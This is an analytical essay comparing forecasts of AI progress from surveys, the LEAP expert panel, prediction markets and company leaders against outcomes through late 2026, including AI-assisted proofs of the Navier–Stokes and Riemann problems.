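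The participants made the opposite error about public opinion. Few Americans came to regard technology as the country's biggest problem, less than a third of the share forecast. Some of those with the highest forecasts had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to alarm the public within the year.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk levels of its models. The median participant put the chance of an increase at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Many participants doubted that a model could give a novice real help with weapons in the last category. OpenAI raised all three levels. The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before forecasts about it could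 be scored.

Some participants also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. By Epoch AI's figures, about 77% of the 906 valid ranges contained it, close to the ideal 80%. The proportion was 87% for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% for revenue. But only about a third of those who answered each question gave a valid range, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

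A self-selected crowd with extreme views did better on benchmarks than the XPT's participants, partly because its task was easier. It forecast only one year ahead, and AI Digest showed the latest scores beside the questions. Its members also followed AI news closely enough to react to o3 within weeks, whereas many XPT superforecasters had missed the news about Minerva.

Selection probably helped too, because people who expect rapid progress will forecast well in a year of rapid progress. The same kind of group would have done badly in 1967, when Marvin Minsky expected machines to master most of human intellect within a generation. In the AI Digest group, participants who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but scored slightly worse, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Nine in ten of all participants expected HLMI by 2040, so the survey can't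 show how people who doubted AI altogether would have done.

### The design of LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute began a more representative exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. It sends questions to the same people every month so that it can eventually compare their track records. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

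LEAP's organisers chose experts whom policymakers might consult, so LEAP is a better guide to respectable opinion than the AI Digest survey. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote out their reasons. The four kinds of expert gave much the same forecasts. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts, and the public usually expected even less.

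For most quantities, panellists give a median and a range instead of a single number. This lets Murphy and colleagues separate how unsure each expert is from how much the experts disagree. The usual way to do so is to split the total variance of the forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central forecasts

Across LEAP's questions, 51% of the variation comes from disagreement between experts and 49% from the experts' own uncertainty. As an example of how this split is calculated, if one expert expects a score of 60 and another 90, each with a standard deviation of 10, their own uncertainty contributes 100 to the variance and their disagreement 225, so disagreement makes up about 70% of the total.

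### Forecasting what colleagues will say

LEAP's organisers wrote short descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid version, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. There is no objective measure of which description fits the world best, so the organisers asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one in December 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% would choose slow progress.

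Murphy and colleagues originally reported these answers as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. Readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not the probability of an outcome. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may give the candidate a 90% chance of winning.

Two panellists can give the same answer but believe different things. Suppose Anna is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid. Ben sees a 25% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everyone on the panel will call progress rapid, and thinks that otherwise nobody will. Both answer 25%, although Anna gives rapid progress no chance. Their answers measure only the chance that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid".

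The institute accepted the criticism and reworded its results as predicted shares of the panel. The original wording had made the experts' answers look like direct forecasts of AI progress, when they were partly forecasts of how other panelists would answer. People can be poor at predicting their colleagues' views. In the 2022 survey, language researchers misjudged their colleagues' opinion of scaling by thirty percentage points. For a later question about general AI, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree it existed. The answer still depends on colleagues' opinions, but it is at least the probability of a definite event.

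### LEAP's benchmark forecasts against results

LEAP's forecasts about benchmarks are easier to check, and several have already proved too low.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of | Median expert | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 2026 | 14% | 33% or 53%, depending on the source |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 2030 | 33% | the same |
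| METR's 80% time horizon | 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The largest error was on FrontierMath. In 2025, the median expert predicted that AI would score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. Todd, who sits on the panel, reports that AI reached 94% in September 2026, more than four years before the end of 2030. In August 2025, he had predicted 32% by the end of 2026. He says this was more optimistic than most forecasts, but the AI Digest crowd had already predicted 40% by the end of 2025.

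Todd thinks he misjudged how test scores rise. They tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near the bottom and top and quickly in the middle, so equal amounts of progress produce unequal gains in percentage points. Analysts often convert a score p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns the curve into a straight line. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, and to 94% in the first nine months of 2026. In log-odds, those scores are −3.9, −0.4 and 2.8, so the gains were 3.5 and 3.1, which is fairly steady progress.

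Extending the 2025 line from its starting score of 2% gives about 90% for September 2026. Starting from the later 18.7% that Epoch AI measured for o3 gives only about 60%, but even that slower line passes 75% in the spring of 2027. The panel answered before the score for the end of 2025 existed, so it could not have drawn either line in full, but its forecast could be right only if progress slowed sharply.

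LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025. That matched the median expert's forecast for 2030 and was more than double the median forecast for 2026. But Todd says AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

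The two figures are probably compatible. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the relevant set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five (33%). Solving eight would give 53%, so Todd may be citing a different model or a later run on the same set. The small number of problems also makes the result weaker evidence. The forecast of 14% was equivalent to solving about two problems, and each of the four best models had solved one when the survey began. Chance could easily move a score on such a short test by twelve percentage points. The forecast was still too low, because the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher regardless of the results on later sets.

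Todd also reports that most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the true figure was 5.7%. This miss is less serious than it seems, because LEAP's organisers had shown the panel a figure of 2% for November 2024, taken from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%, so panellists who thought they were predicting a doubling were actually predicting almost no change. The AI Digest participants had similarly started from an outdated figure for revenue.

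The experts came closer on time horizons. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would take to do the longest software task that a model can complete 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the panel received the question on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd dates the same milestone to April, probably because he uses the date the model appeared.

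The experts' median implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months, roughly METR's estimate of the average pace since 2019. Todd predicted six hours, which implied a doubling about every four months, and in October he judged that he was on track. Progress had been faster since 2024, but in early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. By the end of 2025 he had stopped doing this, and his forecasts improved.

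## Forecasts of AI solving famous mathematical problems

Forecasters in the surveys and tournaments of the past ten years made some of their largest errors in mathematics, but most of the questions were about contests and tests with known answers. Forecasting when AI will solve an unsolved problem is harder. From late 2024, AI researchers, the LEAP panel, users of prediction websites and several prominent individuals all made such forecasts about nearly the same event.

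Most of their forecasts were about the Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute posed in 2000. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2003. The other six included the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem and P versus NP, which is about whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.

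### The forecasts side by side

Todd reports the date for AI researchers from the fourth ESPAI survey, of over 1,000 people. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the answers of 277 experts. The other forecasts come from a play-money market, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, and two Metaculus questions, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) and one by isinlor (2020).

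| Forecasters | Asked | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a long-standing open problem | Median date about 2054 |
| Play-money market | July 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem | 31% before 2030 |
| Metaculus users | August 2025 | AI does so independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | 27% before 2030, median date 2035 |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or "substantially" assists | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
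| Metaculus users | November 2025 | AI solves the next Millennium problem to fall | 38% |

A straight line between the LEAP experts' forecasts for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% in about 2038, sixteen years before the ESPAI date. The wording may explain part of this gap, since LEAP also counted problems that AI substantially helped to solve. The gap may also partly reflect AI reaching the Olympiad gold-medal standard between the two surveys.

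The Metaculus users gave a higher probability for 2030 than the LEAP experts did, and the difference in wording can't explain this. An AI that solves a problem independently has also assisted in solving it, so the Metaculus event should be less likely. Only 18 people had answered on Metaculus, and they were evidently more optimistic than LEAP's panel. They also hardly reacted to the next ten months of progress, and by June 2026 the Metaculus median had moved four months later, to December 2035.

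The LEAP experts disagreed widely. The middle half of their forecasts ranged from 3% to 20% for 2027, from 10% to 50% for 2030, and from 30% to 81% for 2040. For 2040, a tenth of the experts answered 95% or more, and another tenth answered 10% or less. The median forecasts of superforecasters and the public were close to the experts' median.

Individuals were often blunter. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president said that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of the problems. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted that AI would succeed with such problems. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called it "pure fantasy". That phrase gives no probability, so it can't be given a Brier score, but few readers would take it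 to mean a chance as high as 10%. Todd's own estimate was 7% by December 2027.

In 2025, Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt bet money against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. He had conceded by August 2026, before AI solved either of the Millennium problems below.

### Navier–Stokes, September 2026

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company then set groups of AI agents, running on an unreleased model, to work on all the open problems and some easier questions. Some groups tried to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations, and others tried to disprove it.

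Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, gave them the new result and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the answer on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. The answer is a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had already released, needed another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

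The proof settles the Clay Institute's official version of the problem, which includes an outside force that some mathematicians regard as a loophole. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society wrote cautiously in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that a major problem "may finally have been resolved".

Since then, the dispute has been mostly about credit. The rumour turned out to be about Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a version of the problem without viscosity. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the worry that researchers can't safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but it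 can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to train its models. Williams' *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) reports that on 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

### The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked to, but improved a related result in the attempt.

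*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's announcement, which describes how he and Claude divided the work. They had been combining two quite different ideas, one of them new, in a simplified setting. Alpöge guided the work to the corresponding situation in the full problem, and from there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude, which matters for dividing the credit but not for whether the proof is right.

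The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day, though it is about 17 million lines long. Two of the programs they used have been formally proved incapable of accepting a false proof. Separately, Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's working guide, written with three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen statements it does not prove.

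Forecasters had not expected this, even after the Navier–Stokes result. Williams reports that LEAP's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The Metaculus forecast was about 2035 just before the announcement, and it had been in the 2040s as late as July. Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035.

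### How the wording affects the score

The milestone came less than two years after researchers made the ESPAI forecast, and about 28 years before the date they gave. A strict reader could reject the Navier–Stokes result because of the outside force, but this would hardly change the error, since the Riemann proof came only ten weeks later. A reader who takes "AI solves" to mean without human help has a better objection to the Riemann proof, but would then have to accept at least part of OpenAI's result, in which people chose the problem and passed ideas around but the agents found the proof.

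LEAP's wording avoids that objection by including substantial assistance. One panellist noted that the criteria required a contribution "likely not producible without AI". Even for a 17-million-line proof, this could be disputed if Alessandro Maria Masullo completes his draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is more than 900 pages long and was written without AI. Somebody could then argue that people were about to prove the hypothesis anyway. Mowshowitz says that by Masullo's own account, the draft is far from ready and has many problems.

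The Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution's publication before it awards the prize money, and in Perelman's case more than seven years passed. Many panelists who gave low forecasts thought this delay made a "yes" by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI achieved. A question that requires the prize itself can't resolve as "yes" for either 2026 result before late 2028, and OpenAI doesn't plan to ask for the money.

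The median of 10% for 2027 therefore mixes opinions about AI with opinions about the Clay Institute's procedures. A panellist who expected a proof in 2026 could still have answered 1%. The forecast for 2040 is a better measure of what the panel thought of AI, because a solution published in 2032 would still count if its prize were awarded seven years later. AI made two such contributions in fifteen months, although the median expert had given a 40% chance that it would make none in the next fifteen years.

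The Metaculus question may stay open for years. No peer-reviewed journal has yet published either proof, and it is hard to judge whether OpenAI's agents were "operating independently". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes them both as autonomous and as directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

### The panellists' reasons

Along with their forecasts, LEAP's panellists wrote down their reasons. Many low forecasters relied on the base rate, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That is a rate of 0.04 a year. If it stayed constant, the chance of at least one more solution within t years would be

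1 − e^(−0.04t)

Counting from September 2025, this gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The median expert's forecasts for the first two dates, 10% and 20%, are almost exactly what you get by assuming that AI would help with every solution but wouldn't make solutions more frequent. Few panellists are likely to have done this calculation, and the match may be a coincidence, but it shows how little acceleration the median forecast implied before 2030.

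An interviewer for the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* suggested that one solved problem is little evidence to base a forecast on. The superforecaster replied that the question "didn't feel harder to forecast" than others, though he added that accuracy would show whether it was. A base rate works while the process behind the events stays the same. The base rate here came from a period when people worked on the problem with little help from machines, so it failed once machines could do research.

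Low forecasters also stressed the gap between Olympiad problems and research. A mathematician on the panel wrote that the Olympiad sets gifted teenagers problems that known techniques can solve in an afternoon, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Others noted that AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. These points were accurate, but AI went from Olympiad gold in July 2025 to solving Navier–Stokes in September 2026, fourteen months later. In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a moderately famous problem in geometry. Todd gives the same gap as one reason for his 7% forecast, because he had expected AI to have more trouble finding new insights than solving hard problems whose answers are known.

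The claim that AI would need "entirely new architectures" was less accurate. OpenAI attributes its result to a model with more training and to thousands of cooperating agents, and mentions no new architecture. Several panellists had thought AI would need a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic programs. But OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes argument before the Lean version existed, so the symbolic part confirmed the proof but wasn't needed to find it.

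It is less clear whether the forecasters who gave low estimates were wrong about creativity. One specialist wrote that current AI could apply known techniques but could not do creative mathematics "at all". Tao said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. The proof may well contain one of these, but nobody yet understands it well enough to say how much of the new mathematics came from Claude. The forecast was still too low, because the question allowed a person to supply some of the ideas.

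The high forecasters' reasons held up better. They said that mathematics suits AI because proofs can be checked, that the Olympiad and FrontierMath results showed rapid progress, and that better language models would be enough when combined with tools such as Lean and human collaborators. The last reason fairly describes how Alpöge worked. A few low forecasters had doubted that training on checkable answers could take a model beyond human experts.

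Many high forecasters also cited the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, within a year or a year and a half. Low forecasters mostly ignored this or dismissed it as corporate talk. He was right about the problem and about two months too early, although a rival company, OpenAI, solved it first. Some high forecasters were right partly for the wrong reason, because they had expected AI to help with Navier–Stokes through numerical exploration, whereas OpenAI describes its proof as analytical.

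### What one event says about a 10% forecast

If LEAP's question resolves as "yes" for 2027, the median expert's forecast of 10% will score 0.81. As with the Olympiad medal, one miss wouldn't prove the forecast wrong, but it would be evidence for the higher forecasts over the lower ones. The 75th-percentile forecast was 20% and the 25th-percentile forecast was 3%, so a "yes" was nearly seven times as probable under the higher one. A "yes" would barely help distinguish between Todd's 7% and the median's 10%.

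The superforecasters' 10% forecast for another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 was a second miss, but it wasn't independent of the first, because anyone who underrated AI's mathematical ability in 2025 and didn't revise that view enough would miss both. The ESPAI result is more informative when compared with the 2016 survey's forecast for the Putnam competition, which was about 26 years too late. Different samples of AI researchers, surveyed eight years apart, predicted AI's mathematical achievements too late by similar margins.

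A single event is much stronger evidence against an extreme forecast than against a moderate one. Mowshowitz reproduces an answer in which Claude gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being solved within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Someone who said 10% would have given the proof 200 times the probability that Claude did. Mowshowitz thinks the model's worst mistake was to overlook that a person who asks such a question may have heard that the proof exists.

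Within a week of the Riemann proof, a real-money market raised the chance of someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks the 5% was too low but that the jump was an overreaction.

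## Predictions by company leaders, and which groups came closest

Forecasts from surveys, panels and prediction websites all put AI's recent results in mathematics much later than they came. People who run or work for AI companies have more often predicted events too early, and several of their best-known predictions named a date that passed without the event happening.

### Radiologists and robotaxis

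Geoffrey Hinton was working part-time at Google when he told a Toronto audience in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though he added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard that uses two AI models to check its verdicts, counts the prediction as a miss. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there was still a shortage in 2025.

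The number of radiologists is a better test of Hinton's advice, which would have steered students away from a profession that was short of staff nine years later, than of his forecast, which was about whether programs would read scans better than radiologists. By 2021, programs had matched radiologists at some single tasks, such as finding breast cancer in mammograms, but none could do the whole job, which also includes deciding which scans a patient needs, comparing them with the patient's history and advising other doctors.

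Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in April 2019, "I feel very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year." He acknowledged that regulators might not approve them everywhere. Tesla carried no passengers in robotaxis in 2020. It opened a small service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee supervising in each car, so Musk's prediction was at least four and a half years too early.

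Driverless taxis did exist by Musk's deadline. In October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, began offering the public rides with nobody at the wheel in part of the Phoenix area. Waymo used laser sensors and detailed maps, which Musk had dismissed as unnecessary. He was roughly right about when such a service would be possible somewhere, but wrong about his own company.

### Ninety percent of the code

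On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The six-month deadline for the 90% forecast was 10 September 2025.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean everyone's code, and wrote that this could eliminate thousands of jobs. But he introduced the forecast with the words "what we are finding", which suggests he was generalising from what he saw at Anthropic.

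The forecast was too early even for Anthropic alone. Just over seven months after Amodei spoke, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI was writing about half the lines the company's engineers merged into its shared code. Only a minority of teams had reached 90%. In May 2026 the company's figure was just over 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Citing the company's share prospectus, Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026. If these figures measure the same thing, Anthropic reached 90% between 14 and 18 months after the forecast, rather than the predicted three to six.

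Anthropic's staff announced success well before then. In autumn 2025, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant all the company's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams". In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads work on the company's coding tool, put the share at "pretty much 100%" (Fortune, 2026), which was higher than the official figure four months later.

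Redwood Research reads the original forecast as giving roughly a 65% chance that AI would reach 90% within six months. On that reading, its Brier score is 0.65², or 0.42. That is worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would get, but much better than the 1 a fully confident wrong forecast would get.

If Amodei meant all professional programming, the forecast looks considerably worse, but it is hard to say how much worse without a comparable count for the whole economy. Anthropic isn't representative of other companies. Unlike a bank that maintains thirty-year-old payment software, it sells a coding tool, gets new models first and employs people who want to find out what those models can do.

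AI's share of code is also a weak guide to its effect on jobs. If a programmer writes as much code as before and AI adds nine times that amount, AI writes 90% of the code without replacing any of the programmer's. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic, where each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Much of the extra code may be worth little. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive.

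In March 2025, Amodei said that programmers would become more productive as long as AI still needed them for some parts of the work, and that AI would eventually take over those parts too. He did not predict immediate job losses. In January 2026 he went further, suggesting that AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months, or by January 2027 at the latest.

### Smarter than any human

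In March 2024 Musk wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts with verdicts, grades this "mostly false" and notes that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to judge. A program that wins a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad is smarter than nearly everyone in one respect, and Musk didn't say which abilities counted.

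As the deadline approached, he said that digital superintelligence, which he now defined as AI "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive in 2025 and, if not, "next year for sure". The date had moved back a year, but his confidence had risen from "probably" to "for sure" and the standard had become much stricter. Taken literally, the new forecast will be wrong if even one person can still beat every machine at a single task on 31 December 2026.

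### How fast *AI 2027* is coming true

Company leaders' remarks are hard to score because they are so imprecise. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is much more precise. It describes how AI might progress from 2025 to the arrival of superintelligence at the end of 2027. The group doesn't run an AI company, but it expected progress about as fast as some company leaders did. Anthropic, for example, said in 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027.

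In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier for each quantity. A multiplier of 1 means that real progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast, as when a measure takes twelve months to reach a level that the scenario gave it after six.

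| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| An AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Combining the multipliers by category gave results between 58% and 66%, which Lifland and Kokotajlo summarised as roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought this was a worse guide. In July 2026 they added that the pace looked more like 75% with more data, though their analysis was preliminary.

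At least one component depends on which version of the forecast is scored. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they originally published, which contained an error and rose faster.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the multiplier of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Dividing by 0.75 gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February the authors expected somewhat later dates than the 0.65 calculation gives, because they thought computing power and research staff would grow more slowly.

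A pace below 1 is less of a failure than it seems, because the scenario showed what its authors thought most likely, and the dates by which they gave superintelligence a 50% chance were later. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, adds that a story built by repeatedly choosing the most likely next step tends to run too fast. Suppose a project has two steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. One year is the most likely time for each step, but the whole project has only a 36% chance of taking two years and a 48% chance of taking four.

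### Todd's ranking of the groups

On 24 October 2026 Todd compared how well several groups had predicted AI progress over the previous eighteen months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. For the most part, only company leaders had overestimated it, "and only a little". He suggested as a rule that what company leaders say will happen in six months will happen in six to eighteen.

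The rule multiplies the time a leader allowed by between one and three. It fits the forecast by Google DeepMind's chief executive that AI would help solve a Millennium problem within eighteen months, since that took about twenty months. It just about fits Amodei's forecast if the forecast was about Anthropic, because that took 14 to 18 months, which is at most three times his later deadline. It fails for Tesla's robotaxis, which took more than three and a half times as long as Musk had allowed. It can't yet be tested on Hinton's forecast, where tripling the time gives 2031, or on Musk's forecast about AI smarter than any human, where it gives mid-2029.

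Todd devised the rule after seeing the results, and only for recent forecasts about AI. It would have done badly in the 1960s, when Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can.

Todd's ranking has a similar weakness, because he chose which questions to discuss and scored himself as well as others. He reviewed five forecasts he had made for the LEAP panel, of which three were within his stated ranges and two were much too low. In March 2025 he had also argued in an article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, which many readers dismissed as industry hype. A finding that nearly everyone underestimated AI supports his argument, although he is open about his own errors.

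Company leaders' place at the top of the ranking is also less certain than the rest of the order. LEAP allows a direct comparison of experts, superforecasters and the public, but company leaders did not answer its questions as a group. Todd had to judge them from speeches and interviews, where they chose the subject and seldom gave a probability.

*2025 in AI predictions* concludes nearly the opposite, that most forecasts about 2025 overestimated AI. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem that year, and another expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which the best model reached 37.2%. The two findings are compatible because they concern different people. The collection consists of notable public predictions, which lean towards early dates, as the older catalogues did, whereas Todd's panel answered whatever its organisers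 asked. AI Forecast Ledger has the same bias as the collection because it aims to record the "loudest" predictions, and four of its five settled forecasts were wrong.

### Early test results, late effects on jobs

The subject of a forecast may matter as much as who makes it. In 2023 Open Philanthropy published an analysis of AI questions from a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Nobody else had thoroughly checked the analysis, but the predictions by company leaders and AI researchers fit this pattern quite well. Hinton's seemed most wrong when applied to hospital staffing, and Amodei's when applied to programmers' jobs.

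AI models have not always reached benchmark scores earlier than forecast. Epoch AI found that most of the AI Digest crowd's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were close, and *AI 2027* predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than models achieved.

A forecaster can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the length of software task that AI would complete half the time by the end of the year. Weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the model before it, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours. In November METR reported up to 27 hours for public models. It had switched to new, harder tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but her first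 forecast may turn out closer than her revised one.

Forecasts of large economic effects have mostly been too early. Todd and most other forecasters expected no big change in national output or employment by late 2026, and he reports that they were right. Use of AI at work, however, slightly exceeded LEAP's forecast for 2025.

Revenue is the clearest exception to the pattern. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

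AI companies' revenue can grow quickly while affecting employment only slowly, because a firm can buy its staff access to a model in an afternoon but needs much longer to reorganise their work around it. That revenue is also still small compared with the world economy. A hundred billion dollars is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, so revenue could double again without showing up in the growth figures.

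### What leaders know and what they gain

Company leaders see results that outsiders don't. When Amodei spoke in March 2025, he could watch Anthropic's engineers trying models that nobody else had, but he still got the date wrong. A month earlier, Claude had written only a few percent of the company's code. He was right that the share would rise very fast, and it reached about half by the autumn. The next forty percentage points took most of another year. Musk had all of Tesla's driving data and made a larger mistake. Leaders can use inside information to judge how good a system has become, but it is much less useful for judging how long the remaining problems will take to solve.

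Leaders also benefit when people believe in rapid progress. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares when it published figures on how much of its code Claude wrote. In the same publication, the company called for an industry-wide pause in AI development. A warning that a product may become dangerously powerful can also advertise it, but the call for a pause makes the share sale less plausible as the only reason for publishing.

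Commercial interest can't explain every predicted date that was too early, since Hinton had little to gain from discouraging medical students. Companies also sometimes underestimate AI progress. In 2025 OpenAI predicted that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, but its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

OpenAI made its forecast in a written company statement, while Amodei and Musk were speaking or posting casually. Redwood Research recommends giving little weight to Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks and more to precise claims in Anthropic's technical documents, where the company has stronger safeguards against false statements. Factual claims in a share prospectus deserve similar trust because investors can sue over errors.

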